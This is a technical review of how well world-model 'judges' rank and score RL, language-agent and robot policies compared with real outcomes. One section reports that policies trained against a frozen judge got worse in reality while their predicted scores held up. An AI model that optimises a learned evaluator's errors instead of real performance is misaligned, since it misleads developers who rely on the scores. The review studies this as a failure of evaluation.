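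Shared errors canceled, as the simulation identity allows. On the walking task, the judge's error about the gap between two checkpoints from the same training run was 0.11 times the sum of its separate errors on the two checkpoints. The judge misordered 4.4% of these same-run pairs, compared with 19.1% of pairs from different seeds. On the running task, the same-run ratio was 0.67, slightly higher than the ratio of about 0.61 for less closely related policies, so a developer can't assume that closely related policies are easier to compare.

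Choosing one policy is a different test from ranking all of them. Ariq and Ahmad drew 200 random pools of candidates at each of several sizes, took the policy the judge scored highest in each pool, and measured the normalised gap between its real return and the best real return in the pool. Going from 8 to 32 candidates almost eliminated this gap for running but nearly doubled it for walking. The selection effect explains how a larger pool can lead to a worse choice. If all the candidates were equally good and the judge's errors followed a bell curve, the top-scored policy would be overrated by an average of 1.4 standard deviations in a pool of 8 and 2.1 in a pool of 32.

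The judge still did much better than fitted Q evaluation, which estimates a policy's value from logs without predicting rollouts. The policies selected by fitted Q evaluation fell short by 0.189 for running and 0.131 for walking, compared with 0.0004 and 0.069 for those selected by the world model.

### Auditing the ranking with a few real rollouts

Ariq and Ahmad hoped that shared errors would also make audits cheap. To audit policies i and j, they ran both for real from the same starting state x and recorded each policy's error D(x), its real return minus its predicted return. The corrected gap between the policies is the predicted gap plus the average of D_i(x) − D_j(x). (Prediction-powered inference, a more general method, also corrects many cheap predictions with a few true outcomes.) If the judge's errors on the two policies rise and fall together from one starting state to the next,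 subtracting them removes much of the noise:

Var(D_i − D_j) = 2σ²(1 − r),

where σ² is the variance of each policy's error, taken to be the same for both, and r is the correlation between the errors. With r = 0.75, pairing would halve the standard deviation, and a quarter as many audits would do. The measured correlations were close to zero, and pairing changed the standard deviation by less than 3% on either task.

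This is compatible with the good rankings because a ranking depends on each policy's average error, and two policies can have similar averages even if their errors on individual rollouts are unrelated. In closed loop, two policies that start in the same state soon move differently, so the world model makes different errors for each. On the walking task, the correlation fell from 0.164 to 0.024 as the states the policies visited became less alike.

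The audit procedure, RAVEL, works as a tournament. The judge's scores determine which pairs to audit, but RAVEL eliminates a policy only when real outcomes show, with high confidence, that another is better. If several policies survive, it reports the choice as unresolved. The margin of error after n audits of a pair is

u(n) = B · √(2·ln(2K(K − 1)N/δ) / n),

where K is the number of candidates, N the maximum number of audits per pair, δ the accepted chance that any interval is wrong, and B the largest error in a gap that the procedure allows for. With eight candidates, at most eight audits per pair and δ = 0.05, the margin after all eight audits is still about 1.6 times B. Such an interval is wider than the whole range of errors assumed at the start, so it's not surprising that RAVEL certified few decisions. Its intervals contained the true gap more than 99% of the time, which is safe but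 of little use to someone who has to choose.

Even without a certificate, audits can improve the choice. On the walking task, two audits per policy (16 real rollouts in all) cut the shortfall from 0.069 to 0.032, and eight per policy cut it to 0.018. Ariq and Ahmad compared this with successive halving, which doesn't use the world model and repeatedly drops the worse half of the candidates after real trials. Its shortfall was 0.036 with the smaller budget and 0.012 with the larger one, so the judge helped only when real rollouts were scarce. On the running task, choosing with two audits per policy was worse than relying on the judge alone (0.0031 against 0.0004), presumably because the judge was already nearly right and two rollouts gave a noisier estimate. Ariq and Ahmad aimed to halve the number of real rollouts needed, but they missed that target on both tasks.

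### Training against the frozen judge

In a further test, Ariq and Ahmad trained ten policies per task for another 500 steps inside the fixed world model. On average, the policies got worse in the real environment. On the running task, one policy's real return fell from 328.8 to 150.0 while its predicted return rose from 371.6 to 372.9, so a developer relying only on the judge's scores would have missed the decline. Two or four audits per policy caught none of these failures. Eight audits caught two thirds of them on the running task and none on the walking task.

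The theoretical concern with exploitable models is that training will raise predicted returns while real returns fall. Here, predicted returns also fell on average, but by less than real returns. Because training lowered the score it was supposed to raise, it can't have been a very thorough search for the judge's errors, so this is a weak test of exploitation. It does show that a judge can rank a set of policies well and still miss much of the damage when someone modifies them.

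### Grading videos of replayed robot actions

The running and walking judge received exact positions and speeds, and the simulator defined the reward. Robot judges usually have to work from images, and someone has to decide whether the task succeeded. *DreamTrue* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a video world model under these conditions, using the robot simulator RoboTwin 2.0 for the hidden true scores. Four policies attempted three two-armed tasks: hitting a block with a hammer, passing a block between hands, and placing a pair of shoes. Each task had ten starting scenes with ordinary textures and ten with unfamiliar ones, for a total of 240 rollouts across the four policies.

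For each rollout, the DreamTrue model received the first camera images, the instruction and the full sequence of actions, and generated a video. Annotators who didn't know which world model or policy was involved marked each video as a success or a failure, and the majority vote set the label. The team tested an earlier world model, Ctrl-World, the same way.

| | Ctrl-World | DreamTrue |
|---|---|---|
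| Real failures that looked like successes (of 144) | 26 | 12 |
| Real successes that looked like failures (of 96) | 13 | 11 |
| Mean error in success rate (points) | 12.92 | 7.08 |
| Average bias (points) | +5.42 | +0.42 |
| Rank correlation (Spearman's ρ) | 0.850 | 0.937 |

The success rates come from 24 groups of ten rollouts, with one group for each combination of task, setting and policy. Misjudging one video changes a group's rate by up to ten percentage points, and DreamTrue's mean error is equivalent to about 0.7 of a video per group. Its bias is close to zero because 12 false successes nearly cancel 11 false failures. The rank correlation is computed across all 24 groups, so a judge can score higher by separating hard tasks from easy ones as well as good policies from bad ones. The same is true of the pooled correlation in H2RBench.

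A world model trained mostly on successful demonstrations may show an object rising with the gripper even when the gripper has missed it. To correct this, Li, Li and colleagues altered the end points of recorded motions, generated videos of the results, and trained their model, DreamTrue, to avoid defects that a second model had learned to spot from human annotations. On 160 altered motions, people found implausible interactions in 48.12% of videos before this training and 6.25% after it. The training may be why DreamTrue produced fewer false successes than Ctrl-World, but they compared success rates only with Ctrl-World, not with their own model before the training.

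The test was also open loop, so no policy had to react to a generated frame. The recorded actions may also reveal the outcome. If a robot misses a block and reaches for it again, the world model receives the second reach as part of the action sequence. In closed loop, the policy would reach again only if the generated video showed the miss. The result is therefore good evidence about grading recorded action sequences, but weaker evidence about scoring a policy that has never run.

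### Successes that exist only in the world model

Closed-loop tests are easier to arrange in text environments. *Beyond State Consistency* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used WebShop, a simulated shop where an agent must buy the product that matches a description, and TextWorld, a text-adventure game. The policies were language-model agents. The world model was another language model, which an earlier project, Word2World, had trained to predict the next page or game message. Each agent attempted the same 200 tasks in both the real environment and the world model. The researchers then replayed the actions from the world model in the real environment.

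The two weakest agents solved 0% and 3.5% of the real TextWorld tasks. In the world model they solved 42.5% and 37.5%, so the judge overrated both and reversed their order. Most of these successes failed on replay. Huang and colleagues call the simulator too easy because it can leave out obstacles or report unfinished tasks as complete.

A stronger agent, Qwen3-32B, solved 97% of the real tasks and 100% in the world model, an error of three points. But when the researchers replayed its world-model actions in the real game, only 49% of the tasks succeeded. Replay is a strict test, since the agent can't adapt when the real game responds differently, but it shows that a success rate can be nearly correct even when many of the action sequences behind it fail on replay.

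In WebShop, the world model had almost the opposite fault. Four smaller agents hit the 50-step limit in 82% to 97% of their rollouts in the world model, but never in the real shop. The weakest agent failed in the real shop mostly by buying the wrong item, but nearly all its failures in the world model were timeouts, so a developer who read those rollouts would try to fix the wrong problem.

The choice of language model underneath the world model mattered too. These are the WebShop success rates of four agents in the real shop and in two of Word2World's world models:

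| Agent | Real shop | World model built on Qwen2.5-7B | World model built on LLaMA3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14.5% | 16.5% | 27.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 16.5% | 19.0% | 13.5% |
| GPT-4o | 19.0% | 19.0% | 19.0% |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 39.0% | 36.0% |

The Qwen-based judge is accurate to within 2.5 points. The LLaMA-based judge ranks the weakest agent second, but its mean maximum rank violation is only 2.75 points because the three agents it misorders perform about equally well. With 200 tasks each, the real order of those three is also uncertain. We couldn't tell which judge to trust without the real results.

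Huang and colleagues reduced the overrating by training the world model further towards a different goal. They took a fixed reference agent and compared the probability it gave to the next recorded action after reading the real page with the probability after reading the predicted page. The world model's reward was

R = −|log p(action | predicted page) − log p(action | real page)|,

averaged over the words or word fragments of the action. The reward is highest, at zero, when the predicted page makes the recorded action exactly as likely as the real page does. After this training, the share of TextWorld tasks that the two weakest agents solved only in the world model fell from 42.5% to 9.5% and from 34.5% to 17.0%. The judge also put those two agents in the right order.

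### Imitating live services

WebShop and TextWorld are self-contained, while *C-World* (Xi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) covers something closer to office software, with 5,571 tools from 204 applications such as Gmail and GitHub. Its world model is a language model that imitates a tool's replies, using a description of that category of tool and a record of the session so far. Nine agents attempted 50 tasks with live services and the same 50 with imitated ones. *C-World* reports a Spearman correlation of 0.883 between the two rankings of the agents and concludes that the imitation can reliably replace live calls.

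Their published scores make it possible to check this. For n agents without ties, Spearman's correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6·Σd² / [n(n² − 1)],

where d is the difference between an agent's two ranks. Between the ranking with imitated services and the overall ranking with live ones, the squared differences add up to 48, so ρ = 1 − 288/720 = 0.60. GPT-5.2, for example, comes third with imitated services and seventh with live ones. The squared differences add up to 14, and ρ to 0.883, only if we rank the agents by their live results after the first turn, before a planning module starts to give them feedback. The published figure therefore seems to describe agreement with the start of the live tasks. GPT-5.2 led at that stage and then lost ground as the tasks went on.

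With nine agents, a correlation must reach about 0.70 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so 0.60 is weak evidence that the imitation preserves the final ranking. A developer who used the imitation to choose one agent would still have done well here, because the agent that scored highest in it, Claude Opus 4.5, came second with live services.

### What single-step tests add

Comparing final scores can show that a judge is wrong without showing where it went wrong. Single-step tests start from a known situation, give the model one action, and compare its prediction with what the environment returned. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) made this as easy as possible by giving the model the complete current state and the code of the tool that the agent was calling. In each of 400 cases from 167 small software environments, the model had to predict the visible reply and every change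 to the stored state.

Seven leading models of early 2026, without extended reasoning, were almost perfect when the action changed nothing. When it did change something, they got the whole new state right in only 10% to 23% of cases. This is partly because the marking was strict. One wrong field fails the case, and some fields hold clock times that nobody could predict. More worrying for a judge, four of the models still got the visible reply exactly right in 50% to 64% of the cases with three or more changes where the predicted state was wrong. For instance, a simulated bank might confirm a transfer without changing the balance. Neither the agent nor a scorer who reads the conversation would notice until a later request depended on the balance.

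Saban, Bannur and colleagues (2026), in *GlobeBench*, removed this help and tested whether models can track the state themselves. In each of the 1,632 items, the model sees a history of actions and replies and must give the reply to one more action. GPT-6 Astra, the best of 20 models, passed 49.57%, and the next best passed 28.13%. All 20 models failed the same 631 items. Average success was 43.49% when the action changed nothing and 5.10% when it changed things beyond those it named.

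In an item that illustrates these failures, a simulated office system decides requests using formulas that depend on a hidden number. Over 720 turns, actions set or changed that number 49 times, but no reply displayed it. GPT-6 Astra correctly worked out that the number was 89 for the first request. Grok 4.6 got 262 and applied all the formulas correctly to that wrong number, so a person reading its answer would find the reasoning sound.

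These figures don't show that long histories or wide effects cause the errors, because nearly all the items with unnamed changes are long, artificial audits in which a single wrong value fails the whole answer. When Saban and colleagues compared only items built from the same template, the disadvantage of long histories disappeared. Four Claude models also refused many items, mostly because of safeguards against cyberattacks, and the benchmark counts refusals as failures.

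*Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026) introduced AgentWorldBench, a less artificial test. The team recorded five leading models working through nine established benchmarks on real terminals, websites, phones and other systems. A language model then grades each predicted reply against the real one on five criteria, including factual accuracy and consistency, so a prediction can differ in wording and still score well. The team's own two world models beat the leading general models on this test, but the smaller one came fifteenth out of 20 on GlobeBench. These results don't contradict each other, because the two tests compared it with different models, but they would lead a developer looking for a good simulator to different choices.

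Single-step scores can also miss a detail that decides whether a rollout succeeds. Huang and colleagues deleted either the product an agent was looking for or some irrelevant products from WebShop pages. On a standard measure of word overlap, pages missing the target product scored 0.961 and pages missing irrelevant products scored 0.803, although only the first deletion stops the agent from succeeding. Their new training method barely changed how often the Qwen-based world model predicted the next WebShop page exactly (79.05% before, 79.19% after), but the share of Qwen3-8B's real successes that also succeeded on replay rose from 34.5% to 48.3%. With the LLaMA-based world model, exact predictions became slightly less frequent, while the same share for GPT-4o rose from 71% to 89%.

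None of these three benchmarks feeds a model's prediction back to it as the next starting point, so they can't measure how errors build up over a rollout. They are most useful for finding specific faults, such as failure to track hidden quantities.

### From checkable environments to uncheckable ones

Researchers chose all these environments because they take little compute to run. Developers most want a judge for tasks where that isn't possible, and those tasks probably differ in other ways too. Environments that take little compute to run tend to have explicit rules, a way to reset and a clear definition of success, all of which are missing when an AI deals with a frustrated customer. They are also easy to record, which is how Ariq and Ahmad could train on 500,000 steps. Ariq and Ahmad didn't test smaller datasets, and a hospital or a drug programme may have only a few hundred cases.

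All this suggests that testbed results are too optimistic, but the bias could also go the other way. Saban and colleagues wrote the rules for more than half of GlobeBench's items, so a model can't have learned those rules from its training data, whereas real shops and customers follow habits that appear throughout that data. Even among checkable environments, accuracy varies widely. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of text world models, cites single-step accuracy of about 99% in games about household chores and school science. In EnvSimBench, none of the seven leading models got more than 23% of the state-changing cases right.

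A few successes are weak evidence that a judging method will work in a new environment. Suppose the method ranks policies well in every environment where it is checked, and that those environments and the next one are random draws from the same population. After two successes out of two, the method could still fail in up to 78% of environments, at 95% confidence. After 20 out of 20, it could fail in up to 14%. More successes would lower this bound, but the bound doesn't hold if researchers check only the environments that are easiest to test, because those aren't a random sample.

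Some developers already propose using world models where no one can check the output. Xi and colleagues suggest using their system to simulate tools that don't exist yet, and the Qwen Team mentions professional settings where actions are irreversible or the software is proprietary. Liu and colleagues are more careful, and say that environments with implicit rules, or where actions can't be executed to see the result, need separate validation.

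A developer with an uncheckable environment has more reason to expect weak policies to be overrated than to expect a rank correlation of 0.96. Overrating has appeared in several quite different settings, including robot videos in GroundedDream and a text adventure in Huang and colleagues' work, but the weakest WebShop agent scored slightly lower in the world model than in the real shop. The strength of the rank correlation varied from task to task, and so did the effect of adding candidates.

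Experimenters could also make testbeds resemble the target more closely. If a company has 5,000 recorded conversations from one assistant, an experimenter can train the judge on 5,000 rollouts from one policy in a checkable environment. The experimenter can hide the variables that the company's logs don't record, then have the judge rank policies that behave differently from the logged one. If the judge ranks them incorrectly, the company has a good reason not to rely on its own judge. If it ranks them correctly, the company still has to argue that its customers are no harder to predict than the simulated ones.

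## Comparisons with trials on real robots

The most direct way to check a world model's scores for robot policies is to run the same policies on the robot. Researchers then don't have to argue that a simulated cheetah or shop resembles the environment they care about. But each real trial takes human work, so these studies compare only two to eight policies, while Ariq and Ahmad compared 45 in simulation. Some of the studies also replay recorded actions, which a developer wouldn't have for an untried policy.

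### Eight versions of one policy in Veo

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* compares eight versions of a policy that Google trained on recordings of people operating two-armed robots. The five tasks mostly involved picking something up and putting it in the right place, such as grapes in one compartment of a box. The 80 combinations of scene and instruction varied the objects' positions, the clutter around them and the backdrop. Some instructions contained typos or were in another language.

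The team ran each version on the real robot and then, from the same first frames, in closed loop inside Veo. People graded the videos. Testing eight versions on 80 combinations gave 640 paired trials, and the whole study used more than 1,600 real trials. The Veo trials ranked the versions accurately, and their predicted success rates rose roughly linearly with the real ones but were too low.

The team thinks such errors occur mainly because Veo still simulates contact poorly, especially with small objects. If a grape disappears from the gripper in the generated video, the grader must record a failure, even if the real robot would have finished the task. A developer could use this method to choose between versions of a policy, but not to tell a customer how often the chosen version will succeed.

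For a version that succeeds half the time, 80 real trials measure the success rate with a standard error of 5.6 percentage points, so the ranking of closely matched versions is uncertain in real trials too.

### Altered scenes rebuilt in reality

The first frame of a rollout can show a scene that doesn't exist. In a second experiment, the team used an image editor to change the picture from the robot's overhead camera, and a separately trained version of Veo generated matching pictures for the other three cameras. The edits added a coloured cloth in the background, a small soft toy, a large soft toy, or an unfamiliar object that the robot had to handle. The team then recreated these scenes as closely as it could on real tables and ran five versions of the policy in them.

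For the version that had done best in ordinary scenes, the judge predicted that the soft toys would have the least effect, a new background more, and an unfamiliar object the most. The real trials largely matched these predictions, with an MMRV of 0.06 and a correlation of 0.86, although the predicted rates were again too low. With so few conditions to compare, a correlation that high could still be due to chance.

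The videos also suggested a cause. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, the policy reached for a banana, a more familiar object. A developer can respond by collecting more recordings with unfamiliar objects.

The judge was less useful for comparing the five versions on unfamiliar objects than on new backgrounds or soft toys. All five did badly with unfamiliar objects, so there was little difference to detect.

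### Hazards found and hazards missed

The Gemini Robotics Team also used the simulator to look for dangerous behaviour. It generated tabletop scenes with matching requests, and a language model kept only those that contained a hazard, left something ambiguous, and required the robot to understand both the picture and the request. In one scene, the robot was asked to quickly grab a red block near a person's hand, and the predicted gripper touched the hand. In another, the predicted robot closed a laptop with a pair of scissors still on it. The team rebuilt these scenes, among others, with props, and the real robot did the same things.

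These replications confirm hazards that the world model had already shown, but they don't measure how many it missed. Suppose a policy would behave dangerously in 20 of 100 scenes, and the world model shows danger in only five of them. All five replications would succeed, and the other 15 dangerous scenes would go undetected. To estimate the number of misses, the team would have to rebuild a random sample of the scenes that looked safe. Even if 50 such scenes produced no accidents, the true danger rate among them could be as high as 5.8%.

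A judge that underestimates success may also underestimate danger. If generated contact tends to break down, a predicted gripper may miss the person's hand for the same reason that it misses the block. Each confirmed hit is a real fault that someone can fix, so the safety tests support using the simulator to search for faults, but they don't support concluding that a policy is safe because the search found none.

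### A familiar task and its reverse

A judge is most useful for policies that do something new. In *SC3-Eval*, Tseng, Hussein and colleagues (2026) tested a judge on such policies. They trained a world model on 381 hours of recordings of a robot clearing a table, with utensils going into one container and rubbish into another. Four of their seven policies did this task. The other three put the same objects in the opposite containers, which the training recordings never showed.

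For each policy, Tseng and colleagues set up 36 or 37 starting conditions and produced three runs from each: one on the robot, one that replayed the robot's actions in the world model, and one in closed loop. Graders watched all the videos in random order and at the same resolution. They weren't told which videos were real, because a grader who knows that a video is generated may judge it differently. For each object, the graders marked whether the robot had followed the instruction, lifted the object and put it in the right place.

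| | Correlation, replay | MMRV, replay | Correlation, closed loop | MMRV, closed loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar task | 0.959 | 0.018 | 0.984 | 0.022 |
| Reversed task | 0.962 | 0.022 | 0.870 | 0.171 |

On the familiar task, the judge did about as well in closed loop as in replay, although we might expect errors to build up as the policy reacts to faulty images. Tseng and colleagues suggest that reacting also helps. If a generated cup drifts by a centimetre, a replayed grasp misses it, but in closed loop the policy sees the cup in its new position and reaches for it there.

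On the reversed task, the judge got much worse in closed loop but not in replay. A developer who tested it only in replay would have concluded that it handled the new task as well as the old one. The comparison covers only three policies, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but the result is a good reason to distrust replay as a substitute for closed-loop tests.

The predictions also got many individual runs wrong despite high correlations. Tseng and colleagues sorted each real run by the first thing that went wrong, if anything did, and checked whether the closed-loop prediction from the same start fell into the same category. It did for 80% of real runs that failed at lifting, 61% of those that failed to follow the instruction, 53% of those with no failure, and only 31% of those that failed at placing. Some of this mismatch may be ordinary variation, since two real runs from the same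 start can also end differently. Still, the predictions are much less reliable for explaining why a policy fails than the correlations suggest.

### A public leaderboard as the reference

Instead of running their own trials, researchers can use results from RoboArena, a public benchmark that ranks general-purpose robot policies by their performance in real trials across many environments and tasks. The robots share a standard arm and camera arrangement called DROID, which is also the name of a large public dataset recorded with it.

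In *RoboWorld*, Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained a world model on the DROID dataset and started its rollouts from the first images of RoboArena episodes. They ran eight policies in closed loop for 4,186 rollouts of 30 seconds each. The language model GPT-4o scored each rollout from 0 to 5, with partial credit for progress. The policies' average scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.989 and a rank correlation of 0.970 with their leaderboard scores.

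The whole evaluation took 100 hours on one high-end graphics processor. At the 25 real rollouts an hour that Ma and colleagues cite, the same number of real trials would take about 167 hours of human work. (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, in *Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation via Autoregressive Video World Models*, report the same correlations for a system called WorldArena. This is an earlier version of the same work, so it doesn't count as a replication.)

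The correlation fell to 0.944 when Gemini 2.5 Flash replaced GPT-4o as the scorer, and to 0.901 when GPT-4o's scores counted only as success or failure.

This is strong evidence that the judge can rank these policies, but it doesn't show whether the judge's scores are calibrated. The judge's average is on a scale from 0 to 5 and the leaderboard uses a different scale, so neither number can be read as an estimate of the other.

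Jeon and colleagues then edited the starting images to look like eight places where robot trials would be difficult, including a nuclear facility, an underwater station and the inside of a spacecraft. The judge's scores in these places still had a correlation of 0.970 with the leaderboard, which they present as a sign that the method could evaluate policies before anyone deploys them there. But the leaderboard's trials did not take place in these settings. The result shows that new scenery hardly changes the judge's ranking, but it does not show whether the true ranking would also stay the same, particularly underwater, where objects move differently.

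### Replaying what the robot already did

Two other studies used RoboArena episodes and reached very different results. Both replayed recorded actions.

In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built HF-WM, a world model meant to predict failures as well as successes. Like the DreamTrue team, they altered recorded actions, for instance by opening the gripper at the wrong moment. No real video existed of what would have happened next, so they rewarded the model for generating videos that followed the altered actions and looked physically possible.

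The test of HF-WM covered six policies, with the same 90 sessions for each, and GPT-5 classified each generated video as a success or failure. The predicted success rates had a correlation of 0.983 with the real ones and differed from them by 2.41 percentage points on average. The paper's rank statistics are consistent with the predictions ordering 13 of the 15 pairs of policies correctly and reversing none. The other two pairs would be one tied in the real results and one tied in the predictions.

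Unlike the comparison with the leaderboard, this one tests calibration, but replay makes the test easier. For a policy that succeeds half the time, the success rates in two separate batches of 90 real trials would differ by about 6 percentage points on average. HF-WM came closer than that partly because the recorded actions reflect chance events in each run and, as in the DreamTrue test, can reveal its outcome.

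Lv, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Skeleton-Grounded Latent Action Model for Robot World Models*, tested their model, SkeLAM, on seven policies and 15 sessions, with human graders. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.609. Only nine of the 105 real episodes were successes, and SkeLAM reproduced a third of them. The published rates imply these counts:

| | Predicted success | Predicted failure |
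|---|---|---|
| Real success | 3 | 6 |
| Real failure | 7 | 89 |

SkeLAM predicted ten successes and the robots achieved nine, so the overall success rate it predicted was almost exactly right. But only three of the predicted successes matched real ones. A judge that called every episode a failure would have been right in 96 of the 105 episodes, compared with SkeLAM's 92, though it would have been useless for ranking policies. With 15 episodes per policy, a single success changes a policy's real success rate by 6.7 points. Lv and colleagues acknowledge that seven policies and nine successes limit what the study can show about ranking.

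We can't tell how much of the gap between 0.983 and 0.609 comes from the world models. HF-WM's training targeted failures, but Tu and colleagues also used six times as many sessions, a different set of policies and a different scorer. To find out which model is better for evaluating policies, someone would have to run both on the same episodes with the same graders.

A third replay study, *WEAVER, Better, Faster, Longer* (Jain, Wu and colleagues, 2026), covered tasks that are harder to simulate, including putting a towel in a basket and pouring coffee beans into a bowl. Some rollouts lasted 40 seconds. The correlation was 0.87 after the team fine-tuned its world model on 50 recordings of each of the five tasks. A developer who wants similar results on new tasks may therefore need a few hundred real rollouts first.

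The study had only two policies to rank, an original and a fine-tuned version. Much of the correlation may come from predicting which tasks are hard.

### Predictions that are too high or too low

Some judges underrate policies and others overrate them. Veo's predicted success rates were too low, as were those of WEAVER before fine-tuning and of the earlier model Ctrl-World in the same study. Yin, Mei and colleagues (2026) warn in *PlayWorld* that models trained on human demonstrations often produce rollouts that lean towards success. Quevedo and colleagues' judge fits that description, since it greatly overrated a policy disturbed by noise. Ctrl-World erred in both directions, since it overrated policies by 5.4 points on average in the DreamTrue experiment.

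The earlier formula for a scorer's mistakes can explain how this happens, because a world model's mistakes have the same effect. If a share b of the real successes turn into failures in the prediction, and a share g of the real failures turn into successes, a policy with a real success rate of p gets a predicted rate of

g + (1 − b − g)·p.

The prediction is too high for policies whose real rate is below g/(b + g) and too low for policies above it. With b = 0.2 and g = 0.1, the crossing point is 33%. A policy with a real rate of 10% would have a predicted rate of 17%, and one with a real rate of 80% would have a predicted rate of 66%. The same judge can therefore produce overestimates in a study of weak policies and underestimates in a study of strong ones.

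SkeLAM's counts give b = 6/9 and g = 7/96, which puts the crossing point at about 10%. The real success rate was 9%, so the errors almost cancelled. If b and g stayed the same for a policy with a real success rate of 80%, SkeLAM's estimate would be 28%. That figure is very rough because b is based on only nine successes, but it shows why a small average error on weak policies does not guarantee calibration on strong ones.

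The order of the policies can flip if b and g differ between them, as with a scorer's mistakes. For instance, a policy that handles objects delicately may lose more of its successes to faulty contact than one that grips them firmly.

Yin and colleagues attribute the optimism to the demonstrations, which rarely show what happens after a bad grasp. They let the robot play instead. A vision-language model proposes tasks, a policy attempts them, and the system can run unattended for up to eight hours.

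They compared six hours of this play with six hours of human demonstrations by measuring how different the generated frames looked from real ones. On recordings of successful runs, the two training sets gave nearly the same error (0.082 for play and 0.084 for demonstrations). On missed grasps, play reduced the error from 0.080 to 0.066. This supports their explanation, because the improvement was much larger for the kind of event that demonstrations leave out.

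Speed settings can also affect a judge's errors. Video generators of this type start from random noise and remove it in a series of steps. Using fewer steps speeds up generation but makes the videos rougher. There is pressure to use fewer because generation is slow. Tseng and colleagues' model takes 2.3 seconds on a current processor to generate what the policy treats as 1.6 seconds of motion.

Jeon and colleagues measured how much video quality fell with fewer steps, using 20-second replays. When they cut Ctrl-World from 50 steps to 4, a standard distance between its videos and real ones rose from 190 to 530. For PersistWorld, a version of Ctrl-World with further training, it rose from 198 to 403. They didn't test how this affected the ranking of policies. But rougher videos could easily cause more real successes to be predicted as failures, and affect some policies more than others, so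 a ranking checked at 50 steps needs to be checked again at 4.

### How much a few policies can show

A correlation calculated from a handful of policies is uncertain, even when it is close to 1. Fisher's method gives an approximate range. It first converts the correlation r into

z = ½ · ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)],

which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3) for n policies. The 95% interval for z runs from 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above it, and converting both ends back gives the interval for r.

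For r = 0.989 and eight policies, z is 2.60 with a standard error of 0.447, which gives an interval of 1.72 to 3.48 for z and 0.94 to 0.998 for r. For r = 0.609 and seven policies, z is 0.71 with a standard error of 0.5, so the interval for r is −0.27 to 0.93.

| Study | Policies | How the policies ran | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jeon and colleagues, partial credit | 8 | Closed loop | 0.989 | 0.94 to 0.998 |
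| Jeon and colleagues, success or failure | 8 | Closed loop | 0.901 | 0.54 to 0.98 |
| Tu and colleagues | 6 | Replay | 0.983 | 0.85 to 0.998 |
| Tseng and colleagues, both tasks | 7 | Closed loop | 0.929 | 0.59 to 0.99 |
| Lv and colleagues | 7 | Replay | 0.609 | −0.27 to 0.93 |

Lv and colleagues' result could have come from a very good judge or a useless one. Jeon and colleagues' main result rules out a poor judge, at least for policies like the eight they tested. That condition matters because Fisher's method treats the policies as a random sample from a larger, roughly bell-shaped population, and these eight were the ones their developers had made public. A developer's next policy may come from a different population, especially if it was trained inside the world model.

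A wide spread of quality makes a high correlation easier to get. Suppose a judge's predicted rates equal the real rates plus a random error with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If the real rates have a standard deviation of s points, the expected correlation is about

s / √(s² + 5²).

For policies that range from very poor to excellent, with s = 25, this is 0.98. For policies of similar quality, it is 0.71 with s = 5 and 0.45 with s = 2.5. The judge is equally accurate in all three cases. Published tests tend to resemble the first case, but a developer comparing this week's version of a policy with last week's is usually in the last.

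Tseng and colleagues' real results show how much one poor policy can raise a correlation. Three of the four policies for the familiar task lifted 61%, 69% and 72% of the objects, and the fourth lifted 15%. A judge that gave the first three identical scores and the fourth a lower one would get a correlation of 0.98 for lifting, but it would not help choose among the three policies that anyone might want to use.

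Tseng and colleagues calculated their correlation from 21 points, because each of the seven policies had a separate rate for following instructions, lifting and placing. These points aren't independent. A robot that reaches for the wrong object is unlikely to place the right one, and all three rates for a policy come from the same 36 or 37 runs. The interval in the table is therefore based on seven policies, which makes it wider than the 0.83 to 0.97 that 21 independent points would give. It is only a rough guide, because the correlation itself still uses all 21 points.

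Pooling the three rates also raises the correlation, just as pooling easy and hard tasks does. The seven policies averaged 80% for following instructions, 50% for lifting and 23% for placing. A judge that gave every policy exactly these three numbers couldn't rank the policies at all, but its scores would still have a correlation of 0.76 with the real rates over the 21 points.

For the familiar task alone, the same kind of judge, using those four policies' averages, would get 0.79. IRASim, one of the world models Tseng and colleagues used for comparison, got 0.730 there in closed loop. Their own model got 0.984, well above the 0.79 baseline, but the part of that figure that concerns ranking policies still depends on only four policies.

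## Comparisons with human graders

A person or an automated grader has to decide whether a generated video shows a success. People did this in the Veo experiments, while Jeon and colleagues used the language model GPT-4o. Researchers can measure an automated grader's errors without running a robot by having people grade the same videos and comparing the results.

### How a language model grades a video

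A vision-language model is a language model that also accepts images. To grade a rollout, a program puts still frames from the video, in order, into a prompt with the robot's instruction and a rubric that describes what earns each grade. The model returns a grade and usually a short explanation.

The simplest rubric has two grades, pass and fail. Jeon and colleagues object that this confuses a policy's failure with a fault in the generated world. When a grape vanishes from the gripper, as in the Veo example, the policy gets a fail even though its actions may have been correct. In Jeon and colleagues' own videos, the scene is usually stable until the robot touches an object, which may then break up or change shape. Pass-or-fail grading therefore removes the most successes from the policies that reach the object most often.

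Their system, RoboWorld, gives partial credit instead.

| Score | What the video shows |
|---|---|
| 5 | The robot completes the task, and the result is stable |
| 4 | The robot handles the right object but doesn't finish, or the world model fails during the handling |
| 3 | The world model fails as the robot makes contact |
| 2 | The robot goes for the object but doesn't interact with it |
| 1 | The world model fails as the robot approaches |
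| 0 | Anything else, such as irrelevant movement |

Each generated frame combines the views from two fixed cameras and one on the robot's wrist. Jeon and colleagues prompt GPT-4o to judge progress from the fixed views and to use the wrist view only to spot faults in the world model, such as an object that is beside the gripper in the fixed views but missing from the wrist view. The wrist camera moves quickly, and most of the visible faults occur in its view. When they let GPT-4o judge success from all three views, the rank correlation with the leaderboard fell from 0.970 to 0.862. Replacing partial credit with pass-or-fail grades lowered it from 0.970 to 0.922. With eight policies, two swaps of neighbouring policies would cause about the same drop, so the evidence for partial credit is fairly weak.

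The rubric doesn't completely separate policy failures from world model failures. A score of 4 can mean that the policy fell just short or that the world model failed, and in the second case nobody knows whether the policy would have finished the task. A policy's average score therefore can't be converted into a success rate.

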